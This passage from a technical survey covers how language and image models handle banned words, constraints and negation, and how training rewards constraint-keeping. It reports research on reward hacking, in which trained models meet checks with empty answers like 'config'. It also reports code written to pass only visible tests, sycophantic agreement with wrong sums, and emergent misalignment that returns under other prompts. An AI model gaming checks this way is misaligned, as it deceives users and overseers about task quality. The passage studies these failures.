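Two language models also acted as guessers. Gemma ranked the target's first token among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of its own prompted descriptions, 17–18% of its blocked ones and 21.1% of those with internal suppression. It reached only 30% on people's descriptions of ten shared words, so its failures are weak evidence that a description was bad.

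### What simple constraints cost

*One Token Away from Collapse* used GPT-4o as a judge and found that constrained answers were on average 31% less comprehensive for GPT-4o-mini and 26% less for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For five other models, the loss was between 17% and 48%. Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering also compared answers from three of the models without knowing which answers were constrained. They rated Llama's constrained answers 27% less comprehensive, so the loss isn't just a result of using GPT-4o as the judge.

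GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in the unconstrained answers and found that the constrained answers kept 49.8% of them. This figure probably overstates the loss. When told not to use lists, Mistral wrote slightly longer answers than usual and GPT-4o rated them nearly as comprehensive, yet they kept only 59% of the claims. Two unconstrained answers to the same question might not share many more.

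The paper argues that instruction tuning ties thorough answers to a habitual layout with a title, bold headings and numbered steps, so a ban that disrupts this layout makes the model switch to a short summary, even though it could write a full answer without the banned word. The same constraints had small and inconsistent effects on the base versions of three of the models, which had no instruction tuning, and this supports the explanation. Qwen's answers also shrank from 448 words to 113 when the prompt told it not to open with a phrase like "Certainly!". But the prompt also told it to start directly with the substance, which could have worked as a request for brevity.

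Simple classifiers could predict an answer's length from the model's activations before it wrote a word, and they worked best for the models that lost most under a ban. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has already planned a short answer. But the prompts included some with bans and some without. If a ban shortens answers drastically, a classifier can predict length just by detecting the ban, so the same pattern would appear even if the model had no plan.

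The loss of quality is easy to miss. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the constrained ones scored only 3.5% lower. When it scored each beside its unconstrained counterpart, the gap was 23.4%. A short answer can be accurate and well written, so a judge that never sees the longer one has little evidence of what is missing. But only the paired test asked about comprehensiveness and told the judge to use the full scale, which would widen the gap by itself. The landlady could avoid both problems with a list of things the guide must cover.

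Most of these models date from 2024, and none was near the frontier by late 2026. Newer models seem to lose less, although the tests measure different things. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took tasks that a model had solved and added five constraints that its own answer already met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of them and GPT-4.1-mini 76.3%. Some of that loss comes from the added length rather than the constraints. In mathematics, six smaller models still solved 93–98% of the tasks when the researchers only made the question longer, and 87–91% when they added the constraints. Claude still solved 96.7% in mathematics, a loss that a longer question alone might explain.

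Lee and colleagues found that three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for an output format without enforcing it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes that such models are immune, citing Claude Opus 4.7's 5.3-point drop on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, when it had to give structured output. None of these tests asked a 2026 frontier model for a long explanation under a word ban, so it is still uncertain how much a ban would worsen something like a stove guide.

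### Checking and rewriting

The last remedy, which needs no special access, is to let the model answer freely and then ask it to rewrite the answer under the constraint. *One Token Away from Collapse* tried this with bans on commas and on "the". Llama's responses kept 49% of the original length when the ban was in the first prompt and 96% when it was applied in a rewrite. The figure rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen.

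These figures measure word count, not content, and cover only ten questions. The rewriting prompt also asked the model to stay comprehensive, while the original prompt did not. Anyone banning a word could first try adding that request to a single prompt, since this is easy to do. Rewriting can also produce clumsy prose. Qwen's explanation of vaccines without "the" recovered from 55 words to 323, partly by dropping articles, as in "prompting immune system to identify".

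The evidence is broader for formats. Lee and colleagues found that, across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Having the model answer first and format afterwards recovered most of the loss, as did letting it reason before answering.

If the banned word is rare, checking first and rewriting only the outputs that fail saves compute. A program has to check the rewrites too. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, one text in a thousand still fails after three attempts. But if the failures come from the same tenth of prompts, on which the model nearly always breaks the ban, more attempts hardly help, and someone has to change the prompt or edit the text by hand.

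Systems usually check for a style with another language model, and that model's mistakes limit how many violations they catch. If 10% of drafts are too chatty and the judge catches 80% of those, the ones it misses make up 2% of all drafts. Repeated rewriting also favours texts that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on how much a violation would cost and whether a program can detect it.

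| | A program can check the constraint | Only a reader or a judge model can |
|---|---|---|
| A violation is a nuisance | State the constraint, search the output and fix what turns up | Say what to write instead and read a sample |
| A violation is costly | State the constraint, check every output, rewrite failures and hold back any that still fail | Say what to write instead, use a judge to sort the drafts, and have a person read each one before release |

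For the cases in the left-hand column, blocking is useful when the banned strings are few and distinctive, and when there are harmless substitutes. Backtracking over whole words is safer than blocking their first tokens. Internal suppression is still experimental.

The landlady can remove "cosy" from one stove guide by searching the text and changing the word herself. A law firm that must keep a client's name out of a published summary should check every draft and hold back any that contains it. Blocking the name during generation would be a poor substitute, because the model might use someone else's name instead.

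## Rewarding constraints in training without losing the answer

A developer who trains a model can reward it for keeping constraints instead of policing its output afterwards. The usual method is to take an ordinary request, add constraints that a program can check, have the model write several answers, and reward each answer for the constraints it meets. If vᵢ is 1 when the answer meets constraint i and 0 when it doesn't, a simple reward for a prompt with n constraints is

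r_ver = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models this way, mostly on 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They took the requests from a public collection and used a list of conflicting constraints to avoid combining them in one prompt. The method takes little human effort because nobody has to read the answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

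Verifiers first became popular for testing models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction, such as "write in more than 400 words". By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types and that the skill didn't extend much beyond them.

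IFBench tests whether models overfit to the constraints they were trained on. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. The requests come from real users' messages that the researchers had kept out of public release. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. These low scores alone don't prove overfitting, because the new constraints are also harder. A training experiment gives better evidence. Models trained on ranges shifted away from the tested ones, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 instead of 1 to 20, did consistently worse than models trained on the tested ranges. Training on a wider range worked about as well as training on the tested one, and often better.

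Training with verifier rewards raised scores on both benchmarks. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model, along with its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general answers.

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward plus a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

A program can check for a word much more easily than for a topic. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) was an early attempt to train a model to avoid a topic on request. The prompt names something to avoid, the "pink elephant", and something to discuss instead, the "grey elephant". The method applies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to critiques and revisions of answers, skipping the usual step of ranking answers. After this training, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2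 did better than the standard chat version and about as well as GPT-4. The researchers made both the training data and the test for this one kind of request, so the result is weak evidence about other prohibitions.

Preference pairs are harder to make when a prompt has several constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints, and only 6% to 26% of each model's answers met them all. Most of those successes came from easy prompts. With the same prompts and starting model, training with DPO gave a score of 79.7% on IFEval, and training with verifier rewards gave 89.7%. The advantage of verifier rewards was much smaller on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, where the scores were 29.3% for DPO and 30.6% for verifier rewards.

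### What the verifier leaves out

The fall in the AlpacaEval score shows that this training made the model's answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a word problem about discounts in a flower shop. The prompt also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, instead of solving the problem.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, by Yoon and colleagues, explains this with Bayes' rule. Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the answer. Then

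p(y|x,c) = p(c|y,x) · p(y|x) / p(c|x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so

p(y|x,c) ∝ p(c|y,x) · p(y|x).

The first factor measures whether the answer meets the constraints, and for a word ban it is 1 or 0. The second is the probability of the answer if the user had made the same request without constraints. The verifier computes only the first factor, so "Stove hot" and a full guide without "cosy" get the same reward. The landlady never wrote that the guide should explain the stove, since that was why she asked for it.

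When the first factor is 0 or 1, this is the same target that Korbak and colleagues proposed for a ban on cursing, and the reference model supplies the second factor. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model should therefore protect the answer, but it is too weak to do so at the coefficient of 0.001 that Yoon and colleagues used.

They also tested frontier models for the same weakness. Each model answered IFBench requests with and without the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers from 1 to 10. All the models answered well without constraints, but adding them lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that met the constraints most often. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request without constraints. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the verifier but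 scored 2.00.

The constraint itself probably caused some of the loss in quality. The judges rated each answer against the request alone, so they may have marked down oddities that the user had asked for. An explanation that can use each word only once will also be worse than an unrestricted one, no matter who writes it. Even so, giving five numbers instead of an explanation is still a failure.

Companies and buyers could easily miss the problem. Artificial Analysis lists IFBench in *All evaluations* among the tests it runs on models, and Yoon and colleagues report that the firm uses only the constraint scores to assess instruction following.

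Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The verifier reward raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model had newly learned to pass, and by 1.26 even on prompts where it had passed before. In one of the latter prompts, the user asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a decent explanation within the limit, while the trained model answered "config".

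The problem is milder in public models. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning raised constraint satisfaction but lowered response quality. That stage also included other tasks, so the verifiers may not be the only cause of the drop in quality.

### Rewarding answers in a normal range

Yoon and colleagues first tried the obvious repair, a bonus for answers that the reference model finds likely given the request alone. They measured this as an average per token,

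ℓ(y) = (1/T) · Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens. Averaging keeps a long guide from scoring lower merely because it is long. But repetition is very predictable, and the smallest model learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell to 1.91.

Their remedy, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Suppose the landlady's prompt has two constraints, the ban on "cosy" and a limit of 150 words. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request without constraints. The program scores both as answers to the request without constraints. Suppose the constrained answer scores ℓ₀ = −1.6 and the free one ℓ₁ = −1.1 (invented figures). These scores become the lower and upper bounds of the range for that prompt.

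During training, an answer below ℓ₀ gets only its verifier reward. An answer between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer above ℓ₁ gets zero, even if it meets every constraint.

| Invented answer | ℓ | Constraints met | Verifier reward | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stove hot" | −4.8 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full guide without "cosy" | −1.3 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
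| Full guide with "cosy" | −1.2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Open the flue" forty times | −0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |

(If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, no answer gets the bonus, and those above ℓ₁ still get zero.)

A bonus of 0.1 can affect training as much as the verifier's reward of 1, because the usual version of GRPO divides each answer's distance from its group's average by the group's standard deviation. If a group has four stubs like "Stove hot" that earn 1 and four full guides that earn 1.1, the average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the stubs end up at −1 and the guides at +1. They would get the same values if the stubs had failed the verifier and earned 0. The bonus therefore matters most when every answer passes, since the verifier's reward is then the same for all of them.

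Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points to 34.64, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it started. The verifier reward alone raised satisfaction by 17.95 points. That difference matters to anyone who needs the constraint met every time, but it is smaller than it looks because some of the extra passes under the verifier reward alone were answers like "config".

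The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, shows what each bound does.

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier reward | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model was a poor substitute. At a coefficient of 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00.

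Each bound is estimated from one sampled answer, so an unlucky sample could give an ordinary good guide a reward of zero. Yoon and colleagues tried eight samples instead, and the results hardly changed. A constraint can also make every good answer look unlikely, which is a harder problem. If the landlady wants her guide in rhyme and the reference model ignores that, ℓ₀ comes from a guide in prose. A proper rhyming guide might then fall below ℓ₀ and miss the bonus.

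Likelihood can also preserve only what the reference model already tends to write. If that model omits the flue, CALIF provides no particular incentive to mention it.

Replacing the likelihood range with a 30-billion-parameter judge model that scores quality gave a similar trade-off. Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality and 26.89 for constraint satisfaction with the judge, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 under CALIF. The final evaluation used the same rating prompt as the judge, which may have inflated the judge-trained model's quality score. CALIF's clearer advantage is that it needs no second model. The earlier reward-model repair by Pyatkin and colleagues, in the last row of the first table, restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the IFBench gain. Its training setup differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough.

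### Writing the content into the reward

*LIFT*, from AI21 Labs, takes a more direct approach by making the content itself a constraint. Each task is to write a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, the section on history must trace the tournament's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Programs check the word count and the language, and a judge model checks the content. Following the outline earns 10% of the reward, and the other constraints earn 90%.

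The landlady's version might require the section on lighting the stove to explain the flue, and the section on ash to specify a metal bucket. These previously unstated requirements are then written down, and training rewards meeting them. In *LIFT*, a language model proposes the content requirements, and it could overlook the flue as easily as the landlady did.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this data and, separately, on IFTrain, the training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench.

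| Score out of 100 | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Under IFTrain, the median length of answers to a set of held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. Some answers contained only the required words. Answers did not collapse this way under LIFT-Train, or under a version of it without outlines, which is closer to IFTrain in form. This supports the idea that the content requirements prevented the collapse, but the topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those requirements.

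LIFT-Train added less than a point on each of three other benchmarks, AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and IFBench. The model avoided the shortcut but learned little about unfamiliar word and format constraints. Its gain on LIFT-Bench was large, but that benchmark uses the same scoring as the training reward. The scoring relies on a judge that agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

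On LIFT-Bench, two strong models scored lower when constraints applied to the whole text than when they applied to single sections. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 out of 1 on whole-text constraints and 0.96 on section constraints, while Kimi K3, an open model, averaged 0.84 and 0.95. The whole-text tasks had far fewer constraints, so the number of constraints can't explain the drop. The much weaker GPT-5 nano scored higher on whole-text constraints, with 0.71 compared to 0.59. A word ban usually covers the whole text, so the strong models' whole-text scores are probably more relevant to it, although the benchmark mixes many kinds of constraint.

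### Relabelling failed answers

All of these rewards work only if some answers succeed, which is less likely when a prompt has many constraints. Partial credit helps, but two answers that each meet three constraints get the same score even if they fail different ones.

*Replay Failures as Successes* changes the prompt to fit the answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a stove guide with a title and a 150-word limit, and bans the word "cosy". The guide meets every requirement except the ban. The program deletes the ban from a copy of the prompt, so the guide counts as a full success for the copy and still as a failure for the original. The same text then has a high reward under one prompt and a low reward under the other, and the prompts differ only in the ban.

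For each prompt, the model writes six answers, and the method picks two failures to relabel. Early in training, the method favors answers with high model uncertainty, for variety. Later it gives more weight to answers that met most of their constraints. That weight starts at 2 and grows by 5% per step.

| IFBench score | Before | Partial credit | Relabelling, random choice | Relabelling, full method |
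|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.2 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

Relabelling beat partial credit for all three models, and roughly half of its advantage remained when the program chose the failures at random. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests stayed about the same.

Relabelling doesn't supply the missing second factor, however. If "Stove hot" breaks one constraint and meets the others, the program can relabel it as a success too. The training data included some constraints on style and coherence, checked by a judge model, which may have made such answers less common. It is hard to tell whether they did, because the paper doesn't report a separate score for how well the answers served the request. A developer could combine relabelling with CALIF's likelihood range or with content requirements,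 though none of these papers reports trying either.

### Asking for the behaviour that training rewards

Sometimes the training signal rewards what a prompt forbids, as the invented style bonus did with "cosy". Correcting the reward would be the best fix, but good rewards take a lot of work to build and some faults are hard to remove.

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt instead. The developer adds a line that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the same answers as before, and leaves the line out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model learns to behave that way only when asked. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025.

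Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction in the training prompts, the model went on to answer unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added line was about capitals instead, it later answered without capitals, still often in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an added line, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish line was added to the Spanish half only, the model reliably used French.

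Tan and colleagues think the added line works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after the Spanish line (invented figures). The training loss for that word is then −log 0.001 ≈ 6.9 without the line and −log 0.9 ≈ 0.1 with it. With so little loss left, training should do little to change the model's general habits. In a follow-up, a line that relied on a made-up association protected the model only after the researchers had taught it that association, which fits this explanation.

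In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method in four settings where the training answers taught something useful along with something unwanted. To test a way of choosing the line, they measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it protected the model from that behaviour afterwards.

| Useful skill | Unwanted habit | Correlation |
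|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive Reddit replies | Being abusive | 0.69 |

The method reduced the unwanted habit in every setting, at least with suitable wording. In the coding test, all the training solutions cheated. Yet with two of the four prompt lines tried, Qwen 2 7B wrote more correct programs after training than before, presumably because it also learned code syntax and how to follow the prompt from those solutions. Prompt lines unrelated to cheating did much worse, so the effect doesn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and use.

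The wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The selection test also failed for the Qwen 2 model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, but they still worked as inoculations.

When Wichers and colleagues applied the method to harmless Reddit data, the model's score fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, but it didn't fall after training on the coding data. Perhaps a model trained on polite replies to requests for abuse learns to follow instructions less closely.

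A more serious objection is that the behaviour may remain and reappear under other prompts. Some of the evidence comes from Tan and colleagues themselves, who studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced these answers in ordinary use, but a later prompt that merely mentioned writing insecure code could bring them back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4.1 and found misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. The absence of misaligned answers under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the behaviour.

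The added line also seems to protect against little beyond what it describes. The models trained with the "malicious" line still wrote insecure code without being asked. The researchers partly intended this, since they wanted to keep the narrow skill, but a developer trying to remove a verbal tic would want the line to mention the tic. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt called for playfulness in general, and the goblin references still spread to other answers.

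Both papers tested fine-tuning on fixed answers, not reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues suggest a version for reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the normal prompt and training then pairs that answer with the altered prompt. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a related idea with reinforcement learning. Their training prompts describe how easily the evaluator falls for flattery, and the prompt used after training describes an evaluator who never does. In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's sums were right, and the reward partly favored agreeing with wrong ones. The model accepted 47.9% of wrong sums after ordinary training and 21.6% on average with the descriptions, though the method failed in three of nine runs.

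None of these experiments trained a model to obey a word ban. A developer whose fine-tuning examples are full of "cosy" could add "Use the word 'cosy'" to the prompts of those examples and leave the rest unchanged. After training, the developer should count how often the model uses the word with and without a ban, under several system prompts, and run IFEval to check whether the model has become worse at following other instructions.

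## Measuring what image models do with "without"

A landlady is advertising a flat that has a desk but no lamp. If she asks an image generator for "a desk without a lamp", she may well get a desk with a lamp on it. Researchers have evidence for several of the steps that cause this error, but they have measured only some of them and inferred the others.

### From captions to the lamp

People who caption a picture mostly mention what they can see. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, searched the 414 million captions of LAION-400M, a popular training collection, and found words like "no", "not" or "without" in only 0.70% of them. Even those captions often didn't describe something missing from the picture, such as one about changing a car battery without losing settings. Paid describers seldom mention absences either. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) studied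 a collection with five descriptions of each picture. Of the pictures with negation in any description, 86% had it in only one of the five.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and many other generators take their text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match pictures with captions. For a batch of pairs, this kind of training lowers the average of

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between caption i and picture j, and τ is a scale factor. A caption only has to fit its own picture better than it fits the others in the batch. If the others show dogs and beaches, the word "desk" is enough and "without" adds nothing. It would help only if the batch also contained a similar desk with a lamp, which rarely happens by chance.

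CLIP encodes negation weakly. Park and colleagues showed it photographs of faces and had it choose between descriptions such as a person wearing glasses and a person not wearing glasses. Its accuracy across 40 attributes was 60.8%, against 50% for guessing. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) reports about 69% accuracy on pairs like "There are tennis players" and "There are no tennis players", so CLIP does encode some information about the "no".

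*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) hypothesizes that a shortage of negated captions causes this weakness. Park and colleagues tested this by generating 229,000 captions with accurate negations and fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder on them. Accuracy on pairs like the tennis one rose from 67% to 80%. Some of the gain may come from extra training on captions in general, because the model also became much better at finding the picture that matches an ordinary caption.

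The image network works from numbers that represent "lamp" much more clearly than "without". *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion drawing glasses for "a man without glasses". Information about the glasses had also spread to the filler positions that pad each prompt to a fixed length, so removing it only from the word "glasses" would leave copies behind.

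A better encoder seems to help in some circumstances. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained the same kind of image network with different encoders, and in its sample pictures the encoders based on language models handled negation better than CLIP did. But *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Park and colleagues' improved encoder, and accuracy on its benchmark rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Perhaps the image network has to train with an encoder before it can use the encoder's distinction between prompts with and without negation. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it.

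The desk in the prompt may also lead the model to draw the lamp. *VSF* (2025) points out that an image network might draw an unwanted item even if the encoder understood the negation, because the item is so strongly associated with the rest of the scene. We can so far only infer how much of the landlady's lamp is due to the word "lamp" and how much to the desk. The CLIP explanation also doesn't apply directly to newer generators that use T5, an encoder trained only on text, although their image networks still learned from captions that seldom mention what is missing.

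### A test with three prompts

To separate the effect of the word "lamp" from the effect of the desk, a tester needs a prompt that doesn't mention the lamp. The table shows results for two invented models.

| Share of pictures with a lamp | "A desk with a lamp" | "A desk" | "A desk without a lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 60% |

In both models, "without" lowers the share of images with a lamp by 35 points compared with "with". For Model A, though, the landlady would do better to leave the lamp out of her prompt, because writing "without a lamp" doubles the rate compared with not mentioning one. For Model B the instruction helps, but the model's tendency to put lamps on desks is strong enough that some still appear.

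The tester should run the three prompts from the same random noise where the generator allows it, and repeat this with many different noise samples. With 100 pictures per prompt, a share near 60% could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

A detector or a question-answering model can then look for lamps. The question-answering model should be asked "Is there a lamp?" for every picture, whatever the prompt said. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight question-answering models with human annotators, and all eight agreed less with people when the question contained the negation. Agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 100 is perfect. The program should also check for the desk, since a picture of an empty room would pass the lamp check.

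### T2I-NSI and its unlabelled cases

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, introduced T2I-NSI, a benchmark of 759,869 prompt pairs about 5,082 objects. Each pair consists of a positive prompt and its negated version. The negation may be a word like "no", a prefix as in "unlit", or an opposite such as "dirty" for "clean", and it may concern an object, a quality or a position. The researchers scored 916,272 images, nearly all of them from three open models. Because of API limits and costs, they tested each of the three closed models on only 228 to 1,200 pairs.

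Three programs rate how clearly each picture shows the concept, from 0 to 1. They are CLIP, a question-answering model and an object detector, and the benchmark takes the median of their ratings. If R⁺ is the median for the positive prompt and R⁻ the median for the negated one, the negation sensitivity index is

NSI = R⁺ − R⁻.

In an invented example, the three programs give the picture for "a desk with a lamp" scores of 0.62, 0.95 and 0.85, and the picture for "a desk without a lamp" scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.55. The medians are 0.85 and 0.55, so the NSI is their difference, 0.30. Perfect suppression would give 1, and a model that ignored "without" would score about 0. A model's overall score is an average over the pairs that gives less weight to those where the programs disagree.

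The benchmark also labels each pair. If R⁺ is at least 0.7, it treats the concept as properly drawn, and the label depends on R⁻. The concept counts as present under both prompts if R⁻ is at least 0.7, suppressed if R⁻ is at most 0.3, and partly suppressed, like the lamp in the example, if R⁻ is in between. Nearly all pairs with R⁺ below 0.7 are labeled weakly rendered.

| | NSI | Suppressed | Partly suppressed | Present under both | Weakly rendered |
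|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 0.3% | 12.1% | 15.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 0.0% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.6% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 2.0% | 19.0% | 7.7% | 71.4% |
| Midjourney v7 ("no" and "not" only) | 0.027 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 67.5% |

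The closed models were tested on prompts from a different source, so Gautam and colleagues reran those prompts on the open models. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the open models averaged 0.027, so its lead is fairly convincing. Midjourney did no better than the open models.

The last column is the main difficulty. The pictures in most of these pairs may be perfectly clear, but CLIP rated most images between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever they showed, so the median can reach 0.7 only if the other two programs both give at least 0.7. For example, a covered fish tank on a table scored 0.62 to 0.65 for the three open models, so its "uncovered" version never received a verdict. These pairs have an average NSI close to zero and make up about two thirds or more of every model's results. They lower the overall score whether or not the model followed the instruction, so FLUX.2's score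 of 0.038 does not mean that it follows 4% of negations.

The class shares are also uncertain because they depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. When the researchers varied these thresholds, the share of pairs without a clear label (the partly suppressed and weakly rendered classes combined) ranged from 10% to 97%.

Annotators judged 300 typical pairs for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. They found the concept present under both prompts in 59.8% of cases and properly suppressed in 6.2%, whereas the programs measured suppression at 0.5% for the same pairs. The table's 8–19% for "present under both" is therefore probably far too low, at least for these two models. The human ratings are also somewhat noisy, since one group of three annotators used the scale inconsistently.

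Inversion, in which a model draws a concept when the prompt negates it but not when the prompt asks for it, occurred in only five of about 456,000 open-model results. Its rarity is not evidence against priming, the idea that naming a banned thing makes it more likely to appear, because inversion is defined by comparison with a prompt that asks for the thing. Model A in the invented table draws twice as many lamps when the prompt negates them as when it doesn't mention them, yet it would never count as a case of inversion. T2I-NSI can't test for priming because it has no prompts that leave the concept unmentioned.

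For all three open models, opposites worked better than "no" or "not". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the negated prompt used an opposite such as "dirty" and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". The programs may recognise some kinds of change better than others, but the result agrees with the advice for text generation to say what to write rather than what to avoid.

### Negated colours and positions

Elfatairy and colleagues' benchmark, NegT2IBench, negates only qualities and relations, such as "a non-red cup" or a backpack that is not above a parking meter. Every object in the prompt has to appear, so a model can't pass by leaving out the cup. The benchmark has 4,800 prompts with up to four statements each. It compares positive and negated prompts with the same number of statements and objects, because prompts with more requirements are harder even without negation. Eleven open model configurations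 produced four pictures per prompt.

A chain of detectors checks each requirement separately. Its results agreed with the majority of three annotators about as well as a single annotator's did with the other two (kappa of 72.0 against 65.6). The researchers had tuned some of the rules on 140 of the 600 annotated pictures, so the detectors' score may be slightly too high.

When the prompt contained one statement, negating it lowered the scores of nine of the eleven configurations, by 22.7 points on average. The other two, both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, did badly with or without the negation. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% on colours, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% on "near" and "far". The whole benchmark contains equal numbers of positive and negative statements. However, 41.5% of the failed statements were negative ones where the picture showed what the prompt forbade, and only 25.9%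 were positive ones that the picture contradicted.

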